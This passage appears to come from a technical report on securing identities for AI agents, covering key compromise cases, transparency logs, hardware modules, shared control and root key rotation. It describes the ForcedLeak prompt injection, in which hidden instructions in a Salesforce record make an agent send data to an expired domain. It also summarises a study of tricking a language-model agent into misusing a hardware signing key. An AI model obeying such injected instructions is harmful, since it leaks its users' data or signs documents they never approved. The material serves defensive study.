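Permanent states make a rollback easier to spot. DNSid's status service reports the agent's state and the time of its last change, and no identity can leave the revoked state. A shop that saw "revoked" on Tuesday and sees "active since March" on Wednesday can tell that something is wrong. A change from suspended to active could be legitimate, so systems that allow suspension need version numbers even more. Orders that release an agent from a restriction need them just as much.

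### A retired name under a new owner

In the last kind of replay, the attacker presents a name that its previous owner gave up, such as a lapsed domain. If a stranger buys example.com after the company that owned it closes, every signature, certificate and status report for payments.example.com is new and correct. Only the shop's records are out of date, because they still list the former customer's account under that name.

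In January 2025, Dylan Ayrey of Truffle Security showed that this works against people's accounts. He bought a failed start-up's domain, recreated its former employees' email addresses, and used "Sign in with Google" to log in to their accounts at outside services, including Slack, ChatGPT, Zoom and a personnel system with tax documents. This worked because the affected services recognised users by email address and domain instead of the permanent number that Google also sends for each user, which would have been different for the recreated accounts. Ayrey counted more than 100,000 domains of failed start-ups for sale.

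A second case that year involved an AI agent. Researchers at Noma Security found that Salesforce still had an expired domain on the list of addresses to which its Agentforce agents could send data. They bought the domain and demonstrated a flaw they called ForcedLeak, in which hidden instructions in a customer record could make an agent send confidential data there. Okta reports that Salesforce has since secured the domain and changed how it enforces the list. The agent's owner had done nothing wrong, and the list was accurate when Salesforce wrote it.

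The simplest defence is never to reassign a name to a new owner, as in Drake's registry. Names computed from keys are also never reassigned, but leased domain names can be.

The dated ownership records in DNSid's history log are meant to make up for this. If the shop has an order from March, it can look up who was responsible in March, even if the domain has a new owner now. The new owner cannot continue the old history without the old keys and has to start a new one. Ihsanullah suggests that a very short history should itself make others cautious.

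This protects the shop only if it stored the company's public key or original log entry when it opened the account, and compares the current record with what it stored. The stranger's record is genuine, names example.com as the accountable entity, and points to a log the stranger chose, which need not mention the earlier company at all. A shop that only runs the DNSid check gets a correct result about the new owner and may apply it to the old owner's account.

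Even then, the shop may not be able to tell an honest company with a new key from a stranger with a new domain, because the draft has no procedure for a company to replace its record-signing key while keeping its history. Ihsanullah allows relying parties to treat such a change as a new identity or as a warning sign. A cautious shop would freeze the account and contact the customer without relying on the domain, for example by calling the telephone number in the original contract.

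## When the root signing key is compromised

The defences against stolen and revoked credentials all rely on signatures that lead back to the root key. If a thief has that key, the shop's server can carry out every check correctly, find fresh status reports and rising version numbers, and still accept the thief's orders.

### What the thief can sign

A thief who copies the root key of the registry that certified the payment agent can invent an agent, such as refunds.example.com, by making a key pair and signing a certificate for it. The thief can also take over an existing name by signing a new certificate for payments.example.com that contains the thief's public key. That certificate is as valid as the company's own, even if the payment agent's private key has never left its chip.

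Revocation doesn't stop this. If the company gets the false certificate revoked, the thief can sign another, or sign a status record that lists the revoked one as active. Some registries use a separate key for status records, but the thief can use the root key to certify a replacement for that key too. Version numbers don't help either, because if the last record the shop saw was version 840, the thief can number the false record 841. If the thief numbers it 1,000,000 instead, the shop will also refuse the registry's later genuine records, because their numbers are lower. The thief can also halt trade in the namespace by marking every honest agent in it as revoked.

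Short certificate lifetimes limit how long a thief can use one agent's stolen key, but a thief with the root key can sign a new certificate every hour. Each shop remains exposed until it removes the root key from its list of trust anchors.

Old records become doubtful as well, since the signer chooses the dates in a certificate. If the company disputes an order from March, a certificate dated March is no longer sufficient proof, because the thief could have signed it last week. The shop would need evidence from a source the thief doesn't control that the certificate existed in March.

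The thief still cannot sign with the company's own key. A shop that stored the payment agent's public key when it opened the account would notice that the key had changed. The thief is also limited to what the root has authority over. In ANS v2, for example, the thief could pose as the company's agent when placing an order, but not as the shop's server, whose certificate comes from a public certificate authority.

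### Copied, used in place, or tricked

A shop that receives a valid signature on a false statement can't tell how the attacker got it. The attacker may have copied the key. They could also have got the signature without copying it, either by taking over a machine that is allowed to request signatures or by deceiving the issuer into signing, as the Princeton researchers did when they diverted the lookups of five certificate authorities.

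The issuer has to find out whether the attacker copied the key, because the remedy depends on it. An attacker with a copy can sign on their own computer. The issuer has no record of those signatures, and locking the attacker out of its network doesn't stop them from signing more. Every relying party therefore has to stop accepting the key.

An attacker who can only request signatures loses that ability once the issuer cuts the connection. If the issuer has a record of each signature, it can revoke the false certificates one by one. But if the attacker has altered the records, the issuer doesn't know which certificates to revoke and may have to stop using the key anyway.

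When an issuer has been deceived, its key is still safe and its records are accurate except for the false claim it believed. The issuer can revoke that one certificate, repair the check that failed, and keep the key.

### DigiNotar, 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority. Browsers worldwide accepted its certificates, and Dutch government services used them. Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues (2012) reconstructed the attack on it for the security company Fox-IT in *Black Tulip*. An intruder broke into DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the network segment with the certificate servers on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. The investigators identified 531 false certificates, 283 of them issued on 10 July, and warned that the list was incomplete.

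DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs with a key without releasing it. Someone had to insert a smartcard to activate each key, but several of DigiNotar's authorities signed revocation lists automatically, so their keys were always active. The intruder controlled all eight certificate servers and could have them request signatures from the module, so the attack didn't require a copy of any key.

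DigiNotar found the first signs on 19 July, when its staff repaired a broken automated test. The test showed that the certificates issued did not match the office records. DigiNotar revoked the false certificates it could find and by the end of the month believed it had contained the incident. It did not promptly tell its customers or the authorities, which is the first criticism in *Operation Black Tulip*, a statement by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

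DigiNotar had missed a certificate that covered all of Google's subdomains. The certificate's serial number survived only in a database file that someone had deleted from the server. On 28 August, 49 days after the first false certificate, a Gmail user in Iran posted a warning he had received from Google Chrome, which applied an extra check to certificates for Google's own sites.

By then, attackers had been using the certificate for weeks to intercept traffic meant for Google. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 internet addresses among the victims, 95% of them in Iran. They counted the addresses from requests that victims' browsers sent to DigiNotar's status service to check whether the certificate was still valid. The count only roughly measures the number of people affected, since several may share an address and some old browsers did not make this check.

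The status service could not protect these users. As DShield's *DigiNotar audit* explains, such a service normally returns "good" for every certificate not on its revocation list, and nobody had added this one. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the service to approve only certificates on a list of known valid ones.

Checking certificates against a list of serial numbers wasn't enough to restore trust in DigiNotar's certificate authorities, because the intruder may have been able to issue certificates with the same serial numbers as genuine ones. Investigators also found signs of tampering in the logs, which were on servers the intruder controlled. Nobody could therefore be sure that any certificate from the affected authorities was genuine. The Dutch government withdrew its trust on 3 September, most browser makers did the same, and a court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September.

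A registry that issues one-hour certificates to agents needs an active signing key day and night, so it would be exposed in the same way, even with a hardware module. The registry can at least send a record of every certificate to a separate machine that the issuing servers cannot alter. Its status service should confirm a certificate only if a hash of the whole certificate, not just the serial number, matches a record. A false certificate with a copied serial number would still have a different hash because it contains a different public key.

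### The Microsoft key that should have been retired

In May and June 2023, the hacking group Storm-0558 read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. According to the official US inquiry, the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group has ties to the Chinese government, and its victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group forged access tokens by signing them with a key that Microsoft had created in 2016. The key served as a trust anchor because Microsoft's mail servers accepted tokens signed with it, although it was not the root of a certificate chain.

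Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced the signing keys for consumer accounts by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a major outage linked to that process. It had no automatic alert for keys that were too old. The 2016 key therefore still worked in 2023, more than two years after its planned retirement.

The key should also have worked only for consumer email. At its customers' request, Microsoft had begun publishing the keys for consumer and business accounts in one place, but it had not properly updated its token-checking software so that it could tell the two kinds of key apart. This flaw let the thieves open essentially any mailbox on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service for organisations.

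The US State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023 through an alert it had written for unusual mailbox access. The alert used a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The thieves had downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft first suspected stolen passwords or infected devices. On 26 June it found that the tokens were signed with the 2016 key but had not come from its identity system.

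That strongly suggests that the key was copied, although nobody has established how the thieves got it. Microsoft investigated 46 explanations. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump, a snapshot of a program's memory taken when the program crashes. It corrected this in March 2024 because it had found no crash dump that contained the key. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its report that month, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the key had been stolen.

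DigiNotar was alerted by a test that compared the certificates its servers had issued with its office records. That kind of test would have found nothing here, because Storm-0558 made its tokens outside Microsoft's servers. The evidence was in the tokens that reached the mail servers, and the Board concluded that Microsoft could probably have caught them by checking whether they followed its own rules for generating tokens. An agent registry could run a similar check if shops sent it the serial numbers of the tokens they accepted and it looked for numbers it had never issued. This would create the same privacy problem as live status checks.

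The case also shows that a key is retired only once relying parties reject it. A registry may stop signing with an old root key, but a thief can still use it at any shop that trusts it. The shop can guard against this by storing an expiry date with every trust anchor.

Each anchor should also cover only a limited set of names. If the shop's server accepts any root in the planned ANS v2 bundle for any name, a thief who steals the least careful authority's key can pose as payments.example.com, even if the company never dealt with that authority. Courtney and colleagues reserve a field in an agent's DNS record for the name of its authority. Shops could use this field to reject certificates from any other authority, but the draft does not yet require it.

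### Can a root revoke itself?

Microsoft ran both the identity system and the mail servers, so it could withdraw the 2016 key itself. An agent registry usually can't do this, because engineers at hundreds of shops may have installed its root by hand, and the registry may not know who they all are. A signed instruction for every server to drop the root would be very useful.

Jahnke (2025), in *Universal Trust Anchor Self-Revocation Extension for Critical Internet Infrastructure*, describes the common view that a root key can't revoke itself. On this view, a shop should act on a revocation only if a key it trusts has signed it. The authority above an agent can sign the revocation of the agent's certificate, but there is no authority above the root, so only the root key could sign its own revocation. The shop needs that revocation precisely when a thief may have the root key, and a thief with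 the key can sign messages too. The shop therefore can't rely on the revocation, because it can't tell whether the owner or the thief sent it.

A shop can safely obey a message revoking a key without knowing who sent it. Suppose the message is "never trust key *K* again", signed with *K*. If the owner signed it, the owner wants the key withdrawn, and the shop should comply. If anybody else signed it, somebody other than the owner can use *K*, which is reason enough to stop trusting the key. Users of PGP, an email encryption program, have revoked their own keys on this principle since the 1990s.

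The same reasoning fails for the message "trust key *K′* instead". The owner would name a new key of their own, and a thief would name a key the thief controls. The shop should accept only the owner's message but can't tell the two apart. After a theft, a root can therefore end trust in itself but can't safely name its successor. The shops have to get the new root another way, for example from a second key they installed beforehand or by contacting the registry outside the system.

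RFC 5011, the 2007 standard for updating DNSSEC trust anchors, lets an owner revoke a key faster than add a new one. The owner revokes a key by setting a "revoke" bit in its DNS record and signing the record with that same key. A resolver, the program that looks up DNS names, must then permanently stop using the key as an anchor. A new key must be signed by an existing anchor, and the resolver must keep finding it in DNS for at least 30 days before trusting it, which gives the owner time to notice a false one. The operators of the DNS root used the revoke bit in January 2019 to retire the root's first key, after putting its successor into service.

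Jahnke proposes a similar mechanism for certificates in an individual Internet-Draft that expired in November 2025. The root authority would check a particular web address at least every six hours for an alarm signed with a separate emergency key. When an alarm appears, two authorised people must confirm the compromise and then use the root key to sign a revocation list that contains the root's own serial number. Jahnke expects this to take at most two hours from the alarm. By comparison, he dates Apple's update against DigiNotar to 9 September 2011, twelve days after the Gmail user's post. The draft leaves the operator to arrange a successor to the root afterwards.

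A careful thief could outlast the interval between checks. Jahnke also claims that no attack could, because a thief who uses the key aggressively would trigger the alarm. But the system only checks for an alarm that somebody posts after discovering the theft, and a thief who signs one false certificate a month may never be discovered. In the Microsoft case, the two hours would have started only in June 2023, after the thieves had been stealing email for weeks. Shops would also need new software, because existing software generally doesn't check whether a root has been revoked.

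A thief can use self-revocation to shut the system down. Jahnke calls this a beneficial outcome, since it ends the thief's ability to forge certificates. But every shop would refuse every agent in the namespace until the shop had installed a new root. A saboteur would want that disruption, and a blackmailer could threaten to cause it. The two-person rule restrains only the owner's staff, because a thief with a copy of the key needs nobody's approval.

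Self-revocation also makes brief access to a key more dangerous. An intruder who can get a hardware module to sign once normally gains one false certificate, which the registry can revoke if it discovers the forgery. With self-revocation, that one signature could permanently revoke the root.

The case for distrust is weaker if the owner signed the revocation by mistake, perhaps after a false alarm. The key is still safe, but the shops have permanently stopped trusting it. Jahnke therefore forbids automatic signing and calls a false trigger a "catastrophic operational risk". For a registry whose agents make payments, self-revocation still seems worth having, because a halt in trade does less harm than orders that nobody can tell from forgeries. But the registry should prepare the successor key before it lets the root key revoke itself.

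### How a log exposes a false certificate

Self-revocation is useful only once somebody has noticed the compromise. A transparency log helps people notice it sooner, because it is a public, append-only record in which they can detect a false or secret entry.

The log's operator arranges the entries in a hash tree. With four entries, the operator computes their hashes *h₁* to *h₄*, and then combines these in pairs:

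*h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)*, *h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)* and *T₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)*.

The top hash *T₄* depends on every entry, so changing any entry would change the hash. The operator signs the top hash together with the number of entries and publishes the result as a checkpoint.

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. Suppose the payment agent's registration is the third entry. The operator gives the shop *h₄* and *h₁₂*. The shop computes *h₃* from the registration itself, combines it with *h₄* to get *h₃₄*, combines that with *h₁₂*, and checks that the result is *T₄*. The shop doesn't need to see the other entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so the proof for a log of a billion entries is about 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte, according to Courtney and colleagues.

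A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries, without changing or removing old ones. After two more registrations, the new top hash is

*T₆ = H(T₄, h₅₆)*, where *h₅₆ = H(h₅, h₆)*.

Anyone who kept the old checkpoint needs only *h₅₆* to check this equation. If the operator had deleted or altered the third entry, the left half of the new tree would no longer be *T₄*, and the check would fail. DigiNotar's intruder could delete database records because nobody outside the company had a checkpoint to compare them with.

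Neither proof shows that an entry is true, so the log also needs monitors, which are programs that read every new entry and look for particular names. The shop can't tell whether a certificate for payments.example.com is genuine, but the company knows which certificates it requested, so its monitor can raise an alarm when any other certificate for that name appears.

If a thief with the root key puts a false certificate in the log, the company's monitor will find it, and if the thief leaves it out, any shop that insists on an inclusion proof will refuse it. Public web certificates work in much the same way, and Chrome has required logging for new ones since 2018. Google could have spotted the false certificate for its domains soon after DigiNotar issued it in 2011 if such logs had been in place.

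A dishonest operator, or someone who has stolen the log's signing key, might keep two versions of the log, showing the shop one with the false certificate and the company one without it. Each version passes its own proofs, so the shop and the company can detect the deception only by comparing checkpoints. Courtney and colleagues propose publishing the top hashes on a ledger that neither the log nor the Registration Authority controls, where everyone can see the same values.

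### What ANS v2 records, and what a log can't stop

The ANS v2 log adds an entry when a registration becomes active, is renewed, is marked as outdated by its owner, expires, or is revoked. The entry for a new registration includes the agent's name and version, the fingerprints of both its certificates, how the company proved that it controls the domain, and which of the Registration Authority's systems handled the request. If an intruder breaks into one of these systems, auditors can list every registration it handled.

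The Registration Authority submits these entries and signs them with a key that the log recognises. A thief who has only the private root key, which signs Identity Certificates, can't add an entry but doesn't need one to forge a certificate. A false Identity Certificate for payments.example.com never appears in the log, so the company's monitor can't detect it.

The shop could still catch the false certificate by looking for its fingerprint in the log. But in the draft's connection procedure, only the caller consults the log, to check the server. The server checks the calling agent's certificate only against the private root, so the shop, which is the server in the chair order, would accept the false certificate. The draft could close this gap by requiring servers to look up the caller's fingerprint too, since the log already contains agents' fingerprints. Courtney and colleagues examine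 break-ins at the Registration Authority, the log, the monitoring service and the event feed, but not at the private certificate authority.

Even for the caller, the log check is optional, and an attacker can force the fallback to the Silver level by blocking access to the log. The same organisation may run both the Registration Authority and the log, and according to the draft, a break-in there could produce forged entries with no independent check. The outside ledger would establish when such an entry was recorded but would not show that it was false.

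A log also has to cover whatever the shop relies on. Storm-0558 forged access tokens, which a log of certificates or registrations would not have shown. Drake's registry has the same problem, because the shop checks a token signed by the Registrar. Logging every token could mean thousands of entries a day for a busy agent. Fewer entries would be needed if the log recorded the agent's public key once and the shop compared it with the key that the sender proves it holds.

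Even when everyone checks the log, it only exposes false registrations after they have been added. Courtney and colleagues list its permanent entries as a defence against false data in the registry, but false registrations become permanent too. The researchers aim to add each entry in under half a second, after which a false registration can pass the shop's checks. If the company's monitor runs once an hour and an employee needs another hour to respond, the thief has up to two hours. A response within two hours may be soon enough to stop forty chairs from leaving the warehouse, but not to stop a bank transfer. An orphaned identity may have no monitor.

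## Hardware modules, shared control and key rotation

A log exposes a false certificate only after somebody has signed it. To prevent the signing, a registry has to protect the root key, usually by keeping it in a hardware security module (HSM). DigiNotar kept its keys in HSMs, but an intruder still used the keys to issue at least 531 false certificates.

### Inside a hardware security module

An HSM is a small computer in a sealed case, with its own processor, memory and source of random numbers. To make a root key, an operator tells the module to create a key pair. The module generates the private key at random, stores it internally, and returns the public key and a handle, a number that identifies the private key without revealing anything about it. To sign a certificate, the registry's software logs in to the module, sends the handle and the certificate's hash, and receives a signature.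 Most modules accept these commands through the standard PKCS#11 interface, so a registry can change suppliers without rewriting its software.

A fire could destroy the module, so the registry needs a second one with the same key. The first module encrypts the private key under another key that only the registry's modules share, and the second module decrypts it internally. An operator can also import a key made on an ordinary computer, but a copy may remain on that computer.

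FIPS 140-3 is the US government's standard for cryptographic modules. Independent laboratories test products against it, and the American and Canadian governments jointly certify those that pass. Level 1, the lowest of four, requires correct cryptography but no special physical protection, so ordinary software can pass. Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show tampering. At Level 3, the module must erase its secrets if someone opens its cover, and it must identify each operator. Level 4 adds detection of intrusion from any direction and protection against abnormal voltages and temperatures. The industry rules for public certificate authorities require Level 3 or an equivalent.

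A FIPS certificate applies to a particular version of a module's hardware and firmware. It doesn't cover who has a login at the registry or what they use the module to sign, so even a module with the highest rating would have signed DigiNotar's false certificates.

### Why the root stays offline

A registry that issues one-hour certificates to 100,000 agents signs 2.4 million of them a day, or about 28 a second. The key that signs them has to stay online, but it doesn't have to be the root key. The root can sign certificates for two or three intermediate keys, each valid for a few years. The operators then disconnect the root's module, lock it in a safe, and take it out only to certify a new intermediate key or sign the list of revoked ones.

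An intruder who takes over an intermediate key can still issue false certificates for agents, but the repair is easier if the root key is kept offline. The operators fetch the root key, use it to revoke the intermediate key's certificate and certify a new key, and the shops keep the trust anchor they already have. If the root key had been online and the intruder had used it, engineers at hundreds of shops would have had to replace the trust anchor by hand. The repair works only if each shop's software checks whether intermediate certificates have been revoked, and much software doesn't.

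The DNS root works in a similar way. Its root key signs only a short list of keys, and another key on that list signs the records. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, keeps the root key offline and uses it about four times a year. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) describes the process as highly transparent, with public signing ceremonies. In February 2020, ICANN had to postpone a ceremony by several days because a safe would not open. The delay did no harm because each ceremony produces signatures for months ahead. An agent registry with an offline root would need a similar reserve of signatures.

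### What a module signs

A hardware module checks that the caller has logged in, and then signs what the caller sends. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (Sambrook and Sovio, 2026) examines the case where the caller is a language-model agent that requests signatures through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect agents to tools. An attacker can trick the agent into using the key even when the key is kept in hardware, which makes the agent another example of Hardy's confused deputy.

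Sambrook and Sovio therefore put several checks between the agent and the key. Before the agent reads anything from outside, the operator's software stores the user's request and, if the document already exists, its hash *h*. The agent has no access to the command that sets *h*. When the agent later asks for a signature on a document *m*, the software forwards the request only if

*Hash(m) = h*.

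The software also checks that the agent is allowed to use this tool and hasn't exceeded its signature quota, which is enforced with session tokens adapted from SAGA. If the agent has fetched a web page during the session, a person must approve the signature. Finally, a second language model judges whether the signature fits the user's original request. This model receives the file's name, size and part of its hash, but not the document or the agent's explanation, so an attacker can't hide instructions for it in the text.

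The main test ran each of twelve attack scenarios four times on each of three language models, for 144 trials. Attacks succeeded in 26 trials (18.1%) without the checks and in none with them (95% confidence interval 0% to 2.6%).

The 18.1% success rate combines two kinds of attack. In 36 trials, the attacker wanted the key itself, which the unprotected agent could read from an ordinary file, and 8 attacks succeeded. In the other 108, the key was already behind the keystore's interface and the attacker wanted a signature on the wrong document, and 18 attacks succeeded. This one-in-six rate best shows the risk that remains when an operator protects the key but not its use.

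The rates before protection are rough because Sambrook and Sovio told the agents to follow all instructions and left out a fourth model, on which only 1 of 48 attacks succeeded. Including that model lowers the rate to 14%. The zero rate with protection is more reliable because it follows from the design: a substituted document has a different hash, and an agent can't read out a key file that doesn't exist. They ran the attacks against a software imitation of an HSM, but the system also passed its functional tests with a real security chip.

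The hash check works only when somebody knows the document in advance. If an employee has approved an order for forty chairs at a fixed price, the company can store the order's hash before the payment agent reads the supplier's emails. If the agent must choose the chairs itself, there is no order to hash in advance, so the system asks a person for approval every time. In tests of this arrangement, attacks that had succeeded in 87% of trials on one model and 100% on another never succeeded. But every blocked request in these trials timed out, which the software treats as a refusal. The tests therefore show that the requests reached a person, but not whether a busy employee would have rejected them.

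The judge would not have helped that employee, since it approved all 264 signing requests in these trials. In a separate test, the judge worked alone and the user had named contract.txt. It blocked all 60 attempts to substitute a file called appendix_b.txt, but none of the 60 attempts to substitute one called contract_v2_final_approved.txt. Sambrook and Sovio conclude that the judge can prevent some interruptions but can't guarantee anything.

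Signing with the hash check took about 10 milliseconds with the software imitation of the chip and 350 milliseconds with the chip itself. The judge added about a second and could handle fewer than one request per second, which is fast enough for furniture orders but far too slow for a registry that signs 28 certificates a second.

A registry could still use the hash check, probably more effectively than an agent could, because it knows what it should sign. Once it has confirmed that a company controls payments.example.com, the name and the public key in the certificate are fixed. A separate machine could hold the approved registrations and compare every certificate with them before sending it to the module. DigiNotar's intruder would then have had to break into that machine too. This protection works only if the module accepts requests by no other route. Sambrook and Sovio make the same point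 about developers' tools, which could otherwise reach an agent's key directly and bypass every check.

### Shared control

Such checks offer little protection if one administrator can switch them off. Under shared control, *n* custodians each hold part of the authority over a key, and at least *k* of them must act before anyone can use it.

In the simplest arrangement, the module activates the key only after *k* custodians have inserted their smartcards. For backups, registries can use secret sharing, which Adi Shamir published in 1979. For a 3-of-5 scheme, the software picks random numbers *a₁* and *a₂* and forms

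*f(x) = s + a₁x + a₂x²*,

where *s* is the private key and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. The first custodian receives *f(1)*, the second *f(2)*, and so on. Any three of these values determine the curve and therefore *s = f(0)*, while two values are compatible with every possible *s* and so reveal nothing about it.

When the custodians combine their shares, the whole key briefly exists on one machine, where an intruder could copy it. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each custodian use their own share to compute part of a signature. The parts combine into an ordinary signature without anyone assembling the key. RFC 9591, published in 2024, specifies one such scheme.

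If an attacker can compromise each custodian independently with probability *p*, the chance of compromising at least *k* of them is

*P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ*, summed from *i = k* to *n*,

where *C(n, i)* is the number of ways to choose *i* custodians out of *n*. For *k* = 3, *n* = 5 and *p* = 0.05, the terms are

*10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.00113 + 0.00003 + 0.0000003 ≈ 0.0012*.

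The risk is about 0.12%, compared with 5% for a key that one person controls.

Requiring more custodians also raises the risk that the key becomes unusable. If each custodian has a 5% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the same formula gives the probability that too few can attend.

| Custodians who must act, out of 5 | Attacker compromises enough of them | Too few can attend |
|---|---|---|
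| 1 | 22.6% | 0.00003% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 22.6% |

A registry that is more concerned about theft than delay might require four custodians, since work that needs an offline root key can usually wait a few days for a custodian to return.

These figures assume that the custodians' risks are independent, but custodians often share equipment or procedures. Suppose each custodian's 5% risk includes a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes all five at once. The risk to the key is then about 1.1%, nine times the earlier result. Adding more custodians can't bring it below 1%, because the flaw would expose them as well.

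In 2017 researchers found such a flaw in chips from Infineon, which had for years generated RSA keys whose private half an attacker could work out from the public half. The chips were in smartcards and computers worldwide and had passed official certification. If all five custodians had used keys made by these chips, the attacker could have worked out their private keys without approaching any of them.

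A shared procedure can be just as dangerous. In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange that required several people to approve each large transfer. The approvers acted honestly and followed the rules, but they all relied on the same web interface, which the thieves had altered to display a harmless transfer. A registry's custodians would face the same risk if they all read the certificate from one screen before inserting their cards. They could instead compare its hash on devices from different makers, with software that different teams maintain.

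The DNS root is a milder example of dependence on one supplier. According to *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026), its operators generated a new root key in 2023 but had to retire it because the modules holding it had reached the end of their manufacturer's support. They moved to another supplier's modules and generated a replacement key in 2024.

### How to replace a root key

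Neither hardware modules nor shared control helps if a thief has already copied the key unnoticed. Regular rotation limits how long an undetected copy remains useful, but only if relying parties stop accepting the old key, as Microsoft's unretired 2016 key showed.

The registry first publishes the new public key, signed with the current root key, and continues to use the current key for everything else. It waits for the shops to add the new key to their trust anchors, then starts signing with it. Shops continue to accept the old key for a while so the registry can switch back if something breaks. Finally, the registry withdraws the old key, and shops must remove it.

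In DNS, the wait follows RFC 5011 and guards against a thief who uses a stolen root key to announce a false successor. *Rolling the root key* (2026), from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, quotes the rule that the wait lasts 30 days or as long as a resolver may cache the first key set containing the new key, whichever is longer. This ensures that the resolver sees the new key in at least two validly signed sets. If a valid set without the key arrives during the wait, the resolver drops the key and would have to restart the wait.

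The thief therefore has to control what the resolver receives for a month, as Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) also explains. The rule protects only the change to a new key, so the thief can still forge records with the stolen current key during that month.

The owner has to wait 30 days too, which is very long in an emergency. Publishing the successor key well before anyone needs it avoids this delay. The DNS root's new key had a standby period of nearly two years, and IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root, said in its announcement that this would also allow an earlier change if necessary. A standby key helps only if the thief doesn't get both keys, so they should be in separate modules.

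### The DNS root key changes of 2018 and 2026

The DNS root has changed its root key twice since 2010, each time after about eight years. Wessels and Arends write that the plan was to change it every three years, while APNIC cites a nominal interval of five. APNIC attributes the long lifetimes to the root's lack of a parent zone. Any other DNS key has a parent zone that can vouch for its replacement, but the owners of resolvers all over the world have to adopt a new root key separately.

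The first change was due in October 2017. Shortly before, a new feature had begun letting resolvers report which root keys they trusted, and some reports listed only the old key. Others were contradictory or named keys that had never existed. ICANN postponed the change by a year to investigate and contacted software developers and resolver operators who had not updated. It made the change on 11 October 2018, reported minimal disruption and found nothing serious enough to justify switching back.

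For the second change, operators added the new key to the root zone on 11 January 2025, and resolvers that followed RFC 5011 could trust it from 10 February. By March 2025, up to 90% of the resolvers that sent reports had adopted it, and in July 2026 ICANN put the figure at over 95%. Each resolver counts equally in these figures, whether it serves one laptop or millions of people.

APNIC counted users instead, using test queries embedded in online advertisements, and got a very different result. In April 2026, fewer than 20% of users behind resolvers that check DNSSEC appeared to be covered by the new key, a result APNIC itself considered improbable. In this test, a resolver reports a missing key by returning an error, which makes the user's device try another resolver that may give a different answer. After APNIC added another query, 12% of users were clearly covered by the new key, 7% clearly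 were not, and most of the rest gave no usable answer.

The root began signing with the new key on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, reports that ICANN said four days later that the change had gone as planned, though it was still evaluating reports that some systems had been affected. ICANN plans to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027. If most users had lacked the new key, the failures would have been obvious, so the resolvers' reports were more reliable.

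Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German trade report, found only isolated problems. One administrator reported that mail servers on older versions of Ubuntu could no longer look up signed domains, so emails got stuck. The owner of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key. The automatic method can also fail. Root.cz's *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery* warned that a resolver may lose its stored keys when somebody moves it to a new machine.

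An agent registry would probably find it harder to change its root. The root is likely to be a fixed entry in software that shops install, such as ANS v2's kit, just as the old key was in that router. The registry would also need reports like the resolvers' to find out which shops are ready for the change, and the current agent drafts don't describe any.

Both DNS root key changes were also planned years ahead, while the old key was still safe. Nobody has yet had to replace the root key after a theft. Some relying parties would be slow to stop trusting a stolen key. In March 2025, about 0.5% of reporting resolvers still trusted the first root key, which ICANN had revoked in 2019, so a thief with that key could still have deceived them.

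### Committing to the next key

An owner can't safely use a stolen root key to name its successor, so KERI has the owner choose the successor beforehand. *Key Event Receipt Infrastructure (KERI) Design* (Smith, 2019) calls this method pre-rotation.

The owner generates two key pairs at the start. The first log entry contains the first public key *pk₁* and a hash of the second,

*c = H(pk₂)*.

To rotate keys, the owner publishes a new entry that contains *pk₂* and the hash of a third public key, and signs it with the second private key. The shop accepts the entry only if *pk₂* hashes to *c* and the signature is valid.

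A thief who steals the first private key can sign orders with it but can't take over the identifier. That would require the second private key, which the owner has never used and can keep in a safe. Until the owner rotates keys, others can see only a hash of the second public key, so someone with a large quantum computer would have no public key from which to work out the private one.

Unlike the 30-day wait, pre-rotation lets the owner replace a stolen key at once, and the shop doesn't have to guess which announcement is genuine. But the shop still accepts the thief's orders until it reads the new entry. The owner also has to keep the next key safe for years without using it. If the owner loses it, they can never rotate again, and if they store it in the same file as the current key, the thief gets both.

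Someone who steals an old "next" key after the owner has used it could write a false continuation of the log. Shops that have already seen the genuine entry will reject the false one, but a new shop has to rely on KERI's witnesses.

The same idea works for conventional roots. RFC 8649 (2019) defines a field in a root certificate for the hash of the next root's public key. A registry that included this field from the start could replace a stolen root without asking every shop to install a new one by hand, as long as the shops' software supports the field. The field would also remove the main danger of self-revocation, because the registry would have chosen the next root's key before anyone could revoke the current root.

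### Keys in the agent's own machine

Agents also need to store their keys, and several kinds of chip could hold them. Drake distinguishes two benefits of such hardware, which can make a key hard to copy and limit how many identities one party can obtain. The TPMs and physical tokens in his strongest tiers do both.

A secure enclave, a protected area inside a processor, makes its key hard to copy, but its owner can often generate another at no cost. A virtual TPM is software that a cloud company runs to imitate a TPM chip for a rented machine. The customer can't easily extract the key, but the cloud company controls the software and can create as many virtual TPMs as it likes. Drake therefore puts both in weaker tiers. Many agents run on rented machines, so operators who want the strongest tier may have to buy separate hardware.

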